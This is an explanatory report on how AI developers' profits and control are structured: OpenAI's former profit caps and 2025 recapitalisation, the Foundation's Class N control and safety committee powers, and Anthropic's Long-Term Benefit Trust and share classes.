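Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that investors have put $1 billion into an AI developer and receive all of its earnings up to a cap of 100 times their investment, or $100 billion. A safety review has found a problem with a new model. If the company releases the model without fixing the problem, there is a 20% chance that it earns $300 billion and an 80% chance that something goes wrong and it earns only $5 billion. If the company waits and fixes the problem, the model earns $40 billion for certain.

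Without a cap, rushing gives investors a 20% chance of $300 billion and an 80% chance of $5 billion, an average of $64 billion. Investors who care only about the average will want to rush. With the cap, the lucky outcome pays them $100 billion instead of $300 billion, so the average falls to $24 billion and they prefer to wait.

But if every payoff is ten times smaller, the best outcome is $30 billion, far below the cap. Rushing is then worth $6.4 billion and waiting $4 billion, so the investors want to rush, as they would without a cap.

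| Case | Average from rushing | Certain from waiting | Investors prefer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $64 billion | $40 billion | Rushing |
| Cap of $100 billion | $24 billion | $40 billion | Waiting |
| Same cap, all payoffs a tenth as large | $6.4 billion | $4 billion | Rushing |

A cap therefore restrains investors only if they think that outcomes above it are reasonably likely. In January 2023 those outcomes were a long way off for OpenAI. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft was entitled to about $105 billion. Apple's net income was then about $100 billion a year, and OpenAI hoped for $1 billion of revenue in 2024. He thought Microsoft would need a decade to collect, even on assumptions he called hugely optimistic. In most decisions about whether to launch a product in spring or wait until autumn, Microsoft would have wanted the same thing with or without a cap.

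Small changes to a cap can also undo its effect. In the invented case, waiting is better for the investors only while the cap is below $180 billion. A $100 billion cap that rises by 20% a year passes that level at the fourth increase, after which the investors again prefer to rush.

A cap that rises each year can make investors less eager to rush. If they expect to reach a fixed cap eventually, they have a reason to hurry the next model, because they would rather have $100 billion in 2030 than in 2040 and gain nothing by waiting. A yearly increase compensates them for waiting. But it can also weaken the cap's protection against reckless bets, and it is hard to know which effect would have been larger at OpenAI.

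Any money above the cap goes to the nonprofit. In the invented case, the nonprofit would receive $200 billion if the gamble succeeded, so it would expect $40 billion from rushing and nothing from waiting. A nonprofit that only wanted as much money as possible for good causes would rush. OpenAI answered that its directors served a mission of safe AI and that those voting on payouts had no stake of their own. That answer relies on the directors' judgment, which the cap doesn't improve.

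A cap also does not determine who controls the company. A company could cap its investors' profits and still give them every seat on the board. They would then decide whether to stop a training run, without weighing the harm a dangerous model might do to other people. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's power came from its control of the general partner. OpenAI later removed the caps and left the nonprofit in control, which shows that capped profits and nonprofit control are separable.

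### The case for limiting extreme profits

Supporters of caps have mostly worried about who gets the money. In 2020 Altman said that a successful OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that no one group of investors should have it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the remark in defence of the caps. OpenAI had made a similar case in 2019, saying it expected success to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

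A cap is also easier to promise early, when extreme profits still look remote. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea, proposing that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. The share given away would rise in steps, like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's profits as a portion of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

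| Profits as a portion of gross world product | Share given away within that bracket |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion that year.

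O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court would judge the directors' decision to promise this much by its expected cost on the day the company made the promise. They assume a 1% chance of such profits and discount future payments at 10% a year, which puts the cost at about $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to stock options, which are cheap when a company grants them and can be worth billions later.

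The windfall clause would do more to spread wealth than to slow companies down. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to always gain from earning more, so that they would have less reason to evade the clause. Even a company in the top bracket would keep half of each additional dollar. If the investors in the invented case gave up half of everything above $100 billion instead of all of it, rushing would be worth $44 billion, which is still more than waiting. OpenAI's cap was stricter, because an investor who reached it got nothing more.

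O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that governments should tax windfall profits instead. They accept that taxes might be better overall, but argue that persuading a few companies is easier than winning political majorities, and that their proposed clause could send money abroad, which most taxes do not.

*Democratising AI* (2023), a later survey of ways to share AI profits, presents the clause as a middle way, out of concern that taxation might not be enough if a few AI companies monopolised the gains. The second objection is that companies will use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid their commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that careful drafting and monitoring would help, but that the clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its commitment.

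### Why OpenAI dropped the caps

Some critics thought the cap on the first investors' profits was too high to matter. A speaker on Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* called a hundredfold gain "almost infinite". According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), Musk testified that capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, but added under cross-examination that with a "super high" cap the company is "really a for-profit".

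The caps evidently mattered to investors. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 OpenAI's unusual structure was hindering its fundraising. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company without caps, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. Altman argued that capping profits had made sense when a single effort might dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. Competition does make it less likely that one company's investors will capture most of the gains. But if profits above the caps had become so unlikely, investors would have given up little by leaving the caps in place. Their insistence on removing the caps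 suggests that at least some of them thought such profits were possible.

Removing the cap helped some investors more than others. Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that early backers such as Khosla Ventures stood to benefit more than the Japanese company SoftBank, which was investing $30 billion at a high valuation. A hundredfold return on that sum would be $3 trillion. New investors could still have disliked the old terms, because earlier investors' growing claims would have competed with theirs.

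OpenAI also argued that the change would be good for the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, which would pay for more philanthropy. OpenAI (2025) also assured California's attorney general that the nonprofit would keep control.

### What replaced the nonprofit's claim

In October 2025, OpenAI's recapitalisation replaced the old claims on its profits with ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, and Microsoft received about 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now share proportionally in any rise in value. OpenAI also announced a warrant that gives the foundation a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

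The foundation thus exchanged its claim to all payouts above the caps for a 26% stake that shares in payouts from the first dollar. In May 2026 that stake was worth nearly $200 billion, according to testimony that Luciano-Adams reports. Whether the foundation would have received more under the old terms depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. If the threshold is $275 billion, as Schizer has it, the old terms would have given the nonprofit more once total payouts passed about $363 billion. At $1 trillion in payouts, it would have received roughly $731 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake.

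Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, makes the critics' case with a more extreme scenario. He cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled only about $272 billion, and the journalist Garrison Lovely's calculation that AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whose 26% stake would now give it about $8 trillion.

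These comparisons leave out the reported yearly increases. After ten increases, the $275 billion threshold would have grown to about $1.7 trillion, and the old terms would have given the foundation more than a 26% stake only if payouts exceeded about $2.25 trillion. The comparisons also assume that OpenAI could have raised the same money with the caps in place. The foundation probably gave up most of the value of an extraordinary success, but it gained a great deal in the more ordinary outcomes where payouts would never have reached the caps.

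The exchange also gave the foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company, a larger financial interest in OpenAI's next release. Under the old terms, a safety review that held back a moderately profitable model would have cost the foundation almost nothing, because nearly all of that profit belonged to others. Now the foundation loses about 26 cents for every dollar of value that OpenAI loses. The foundation's directors may still put safety first.

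Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that OpenAI's profit caps are gone. As of December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have one. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have listed shares with no cap on returns, and DeepSeek has not announced a limit on its owners' returns. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2026 to stop certain revenue-sharing payments once they total $38 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026). That limit applies to a commercial contract, and Microsoft's profit from its OpenAI shares remains uncapped.

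## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company since October 2025

OpenAI dropped its profit caps in October 2025 but kept its nonprofit in control of the company. It had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control as well.

### From the first plan to the final deal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business. According to Fortune (2025), a new public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and only as much control as those shares carried. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* quotes OpenAI as saying that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

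The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the recapitalization because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and each supervises charities in their state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of a charity, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

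In May 2025, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that a future board could therefore, in theory, dismiss Altman again. A funding round led by SoftBank also required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of the year.

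The reversal did not settle how the nonprofit would keep control. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a majority of ordinary shares would put the nonprofit in charge "at least for a while", but that a special class of stock with the right to elect most of the board would be more stable. In a letter that month, Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring, objected that directors of an ordinary PBC would no longer have to put the mission first, which the operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit company had required.

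The final deal dealt with the first problem fully and the second in part. OpenAI signed a memorandum with Bonta's office on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
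| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints all directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

### How 26% of the shares can control the whole board

The Foundation's right to choose OpenAI Group's directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its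 entire 26% and still choose every director. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, OpenAI Group's certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the single share above the round number may well be the Class N share.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they have a limited power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is unusual because Delaware law normally lets only the class that elected a director remove that person without cause. The campaign worries that investors could use the vote against directors they consider too committed to the mission.

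For now, the other shareholders would find it difficult to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to defend the director, about nine-tenths of the remaining 74% would have to go against the director to reach two-thirds. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the deal closed, and without it the others would have only 47%. If the shareholders did succeed, they could remove three of the nine directors in the first year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

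The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for several steps that could weaken its control:

- changing the mission or the company's governance guidelines
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for some Class B common stock
- changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

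Investors therefore cannot vote to end the Foundation's control, but the Foundation can give it up. Under the memorandum, that decision belongs to the Foundation's own board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not give him a veto, however, so he would probably have to go to court to stop the change.

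The Foundation's control is also less direct than it was before October 2025. The nonprofit used to manage the business, but now it appoints the people who oversee the managers. Zvi would have liked it to be able to hire and fire the chief executive itself, because an extra step causes delay when events move quickly.

Class N stock also protects whoever runs the Foundation. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power to appoint the company's board mainly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The shares would then protect OpenAI's leadership from investors without strengthening safety reviews.

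### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The Foundation's strongest safety powers belong to its Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company would need the committee's consent before taking those actions. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it. A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, which sets out the committee's authority in more detail, is not public either.

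The committee has used some of this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee doesn't simply approve every release, but Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the public doesn't know when or why these delays happened. The delays also don't show what would happen if Altman strongly disagreed, since by Kolter's account nobody at OpenAI did.

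The Foundation's board can choose a new chair, because the memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time the deal closed. The board must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. This makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly, but a chair who became inconvenient would need the other directors' support to stay in the role.

### The rule that the mission comes first

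OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation allows its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balancing several interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. A director would violate the certificate by voting to release a model on the grounds that its revenue justifies some extra risk.

Neither the memorandum nor the summary by Delaware's Department of Justice defines "safety and security issues". The memorandum does include everything committee members do in that role, so the committee can probably bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. Other subjects, such as lobbying against a safety law, may fall outside the rule, according to Not For Private Gain.

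A bigger weakness is that the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is very broad. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that both the business and the Foundation will advance this mission, and that the more the business succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have for its work. A director who believes this could sincerely vote for a risky release because they think OpenAI's success is good for humanity. The rule forbids directors to decide for the shareholders' sake, but it can't stop them from believing that what benefits the shareholders also advances the mission.

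Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has also weakened the mission itself. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners in October 2026, accuses the company of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement as part of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring and rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. The memorandum refers to the mission as stated in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so that wording has more legal weight than a statement on a website.

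### Releases, internal use and training runs

The committee can clearly stop a release. Its power over training is less certain, because the documents point in two directions.

On the broader reading, the committee can also stop a training run. Its authority covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development includes training. Its approval right applies to the company's actions in the same area. If reviewers found halfway through a run that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, continuing the run would be an action relating to safety, so the company would need the committee's approval.

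On the narrower reading, the committee can demand better safeguards during a training run but cannot stop it. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" suggests that stopping a release is the committee's strongest power, and neither document mentions stopping training. A company lawyer could also argue that the committee reviews "processes and practices", meaning the general rules for testing models, and cannot decide whether a particular run continues.

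The broader reading fits the purpose of the deal better, since a model can do damage before anyone releases it. But a committee that wanted to stop an expensive training run would prefer explicit authority to do so, which the unpublished contract may provide. Internal use is a borderline case because it is arguably a form of deployment but not a release in the ordinary sense.

The Foundation could still stop a training run indirectly by replacing the company's directors with people who would order a halt. This would require a majority of the Foundation's board, and the run might finish before the new directors could act.

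OpenAI has made one other commitment that could end a training run. In its Charter, it promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general required the company to keep the Charter as its guiding principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain notes that the promise isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate, where it would be legally binding. The promise also depends on OpenAI admitting that a rival is close to AGI and trustworthy.

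### What the committee can find out, and who works for it

As chair of the committee, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The California Attorney General's memorandum also entitles him to all the information the board regularly receives, and anything else it receives about safety and security. This gives him the same access to information as the company's directors, but not the same access as its managers. If engineers find a problem and nobody tells the board, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. A later section describes how findings reach the committee.

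The Foundation can also get information through a services agreement, which requires the company to give it reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. The committee could in principle have a team of OpenAI engineers test a model on its behalf, but their careers would still depend on the company. The committee also could not settle a dispute over access itself, because that right belongs to the whole Foundation board.

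There is little sign that the Foundation has used this right to build an oversight staff. Its first senior hires, in March 2026, were mostly people to run its grant programmes, along with a finance chief and a director of operations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its funding of "AI resilience" work, which includes making models safer. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone at the Foundation whose job was to help oversee the company. The Foundation also still had no chief executive.

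At Musk's trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal role. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. Without staff of their own, the directors have to rely on the people they oversee to explain what test results mean.

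### Nine people on both boards

Two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. The other nine sit on both boards. Adding people has changed the overlap only slightly since the restructuring:

| Date | Foundation directors | Also voting directors of the company | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
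| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

The two directors who joined in July were David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who do not sit on both boards, so any other committee members must come from the nine who do.

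Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the attorneys general's one-year deadline for OpenAI to have a second director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI had planned for an existing director to "transition" into that role, which would have taken a voting member off the company's board. It added a newcomer instead, so all nine dual directors kept their seats. The memorandum's phrase "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

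The overlap between the two boards matters most when the Foundation has to act against the company. A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four dual directors to replace anyone on the company's board, and those four would be voting to remove a colleague or themselves. The nine dual directors could outvote the other two on any question, including whether to keep the Class N stock.

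OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors on both boards learn about problems at the company directly, whereas a fully separate board might know only what the company chose to tell it. The mission rule also removes much of the legal conflict in safety decisions, because the directors owe the same loyalty to the mission in both roles. The conflict remains in other decisions, where the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests.

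The critics worry more about the directors' other interests than about their formal duties. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold personal stakes. Altman also has about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been in talks to supply OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is a business partner of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Together, the two groups name five of the nine dual directors.

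These ties don't prove that anyone has put money before safety, and some are stronger than others. A chipmaker with a $20 billion contract has much more to gain from OpenAI's growth than a bank that uses ChatGPT and can wait for the next model. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can meet the memorandum's requirement of a mostly independent board under a narrow definition of independence. The company's board decides whether directors' other interests count against their independence.

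OpenAI must also train dual directors every year on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps instruct the Foundation's directors on acting independently of the company.

On 31 December 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (December 2026). The rights presumably include the warrant it received in the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. This seems one of the weaker objections. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, so a delay of a few months in 2026 would hardly affect it, while a disaster might wipe it out.

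### How much the control is worth

Some of the deal's harshest critics think its terms are fairly good. Zvi, who called the financial side of the restructuring a theft, wrote that the provisions on control have "real teeth". He doubts they will last, because he expects OpenAI's leaders to keep resisting any control they don't want. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models has since weakened that claim.

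Legal scholars are similarly divided. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Ellen Aprill considers the deal's protections stronger than those in earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

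The *OpenAI Report Card* is more severe, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and that nobody could realistically have expected this structure to put the mission ahead of profits. It also criticises OpenAI for breaking up four safety teams over about two years. The attorneys general did not require OpenAI to keep any particular team, so this criticism concerns a choice the company was free to make. But a committee without staff relies heavily on the company's safety teams, and losing them would leave it with less information.

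Jennings has defended the deal, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". She has also said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta has promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Their best argument is that the December 2024 plan would have left them with almost no say over the business, whereas they can now check the Foundation's conduct against specific written promises. But this would help with a dangerous model only if they learned about the model in time, and the memorandum guarantees their staff no more than quarterly meetings with the company's senior people.

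### What a stock market listing could change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it now expects in 2027. The listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because Class N stock can stay in place while the company sells ordinary shares to the public, much as special shares did at SpaceX and Anthropic.

Banks or large investors might still ask OpenAI to simplify its structure before the listing. Removing the Foundation's right to appoint directors would require the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California. In its September report, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the committee's contract would survive the listing. The parties to a contract can usually amend it by agreement, and nine people sit on the boards of both parties to this one. OpenAI would have to send any material amendment to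 the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require his consent.

A listing could also make it easier for shareholders to remove directors. New shares would dilute the Foundation's 26%, and the Foundation may sell some of its own to pay for grants. If every share carries one vote, the votes needed to remove a director whom the Foundation supports would fall as follows:

| Foundation's stake | Votes needed from all other shares |
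| --- | --- |
| 26% | 90% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 5% | 70% |

Even 70% would be hard to get from thousands of scattered investors, many of whom never vote. The limit of a third of the board per year would still apply unless the Foundation agreed to change it.

If OpenAI went public, outsiders would probably learn more about how the nonprofit's control works. Anthropic had to describe its trust and its founders' votes in its prospectus, and OpenAI would likewise have to explain the Class N stock to investors. It might also have to publish the committee's contract, which could show whether the approval right covers training runs. Bracy wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that reviews these filings, to examine the arrangement before the public can buy shares.

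## How a trust and the founders share control of Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the company's seven co-founders control the vote that fills the other three seats. At OpenAI, by contrast, a single nonprofit appoints every director. Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, and the company added the founders' special vote in 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

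### What the trust is for

Anthropic first planned a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which it wrote into the documents for an early funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic worked with outside lawyers in the meantime to look for flaws in the design. The company settled on a trust that holds a special class of Anthropic shares, called Class T.

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that AI could greatly harm or help people who have no dealings with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't negotiate terms that protect it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with no money at stake and a duty to take other people's interests into account.

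Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with rare and serious matters, not everyday business. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of trying above all to be first to market.

The trustees' legal duty extends beyond safety, though. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit purpose. Directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission when voting on a safety question. An Anthropic trustee who completely ignored the shareholders would be in a weaker legal position than those directors.

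### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. The founders took part, and Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could either help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Under the 2023 design, the trustees elect new members, and each term lasts one year. The founders therefore have no vote on later trustees, but a trustee who no longer has the others' support can lose the seat when the term ends.

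Only one of the first five was still there in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three others:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
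- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government adviser on national security, who joined in October 2026

The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust in January, according to Anthropic (2026), but was no longer a trustee by late October. Because of this turnover, some trustees have had little time to learn how the company works, including Stubbs, who had about a month before the company went public.

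The trust's stock carries no economic rights, so the trustees cannot profit from Anthropic's success through it. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, but they may still be paid, and its 2023 announcement gave no details of their pay. A fixed fee would be much safer than shares, since it would not rise when a new model sells well. But a generous fee could still make a trustee reluctant to upset the colleagues who vote on that trustee's next term.

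### From a minority of the board to a majority

Anthropic gave the trust its power in stages, tied to dates and to how much money the company had raised, and promised it a majority of the board within four years. The delay left time to correct mistakes in an untested design. Anthropic also thought young companies often work best when few people have to agree. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors to fill.

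The trust gained its board majority well before the deadline. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates this to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

By autumn the trust had lost that majority in practice, because one of its seats was empty. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed the directors as of 7 October:

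| Who elected them | Directors |
| --- | --- |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

The charter in force at that time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. If the trust's three directors had wanted to halt a training run and the other three had wanted to continue, Dario Amodei would have decided. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter for its listing, which may have changed this rule. Either way, the trust has a majority only when it fills all four of the seats it is legally entitled to.

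### Why early critics worried about an override

Anthropic wanted to protect the trust from attempts to get around it, but thought its first design might be wrong. It expected the trustees to make most changes by agreement with either the board or the other shareholders. As a "failsafe", it let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew as the trust gained control of more board seats.

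Critics on AI safety forums pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement or disclosed how large a supermajority it would take to abolish the trust. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a few large investors could do so together or would need nearly everyone else's support.

An override can weaken a trust even if nobody uses it, because trustees who know that investors could take away their powers might avoid a confrontation over a profitable model. Without an override, though, the company would be permanently subject to five people who choose their own successors. Anthropic had a good reason to keep some means of correcting mistakes, but it gave outsiders no way to judge how easily investors could use the override.

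### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's first confidential draft of its prospectus gave the founders no special vote, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The company added one in a later draft. By 24 September it was asking shareholders to approve the change, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, which cited The Information. The founders of Palantir, a data company, have a similar arrangement.

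The public prospectus of 26 October 2026 set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
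| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which lets OpenAI's foundation appoint the whole board. Anthropic's Class N shares convert into voting Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of them, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit.

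According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, rather than their ordinary shareholdings.

### The listing and the count of votes

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to a group of technology companies. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

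The offering was about 7% of the shares outstanding, but even a buyer of every Class A share could not have outvoted the founders. On general matters, all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes, and the founders' single share has the other 50.1%. Someone who holds 10% of the Class A votes therefore has 4.99% of the total. The voting weight of the founders' share adjusts automatically when Anthropic issues more stock, so new investors can't dilute it.

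This vote decides the three board seats that the trust does not fill. It also decides shareholder proposals, and it lets the founders block a merger. But the shareholders don't vote on everything:

| Decision | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Electing or removing the trust's four directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Electing the other three directors | Founder LLC |
| Merging with another company | The board and the shareholders, so Founder LLC can block it |
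| Appointing or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Halting a training run or releasing a model | Managers, unless the board steps in |

The last two rows matter most for a safety review, and neither involves a shareholder vote. The founders influence training and releases mainly through their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

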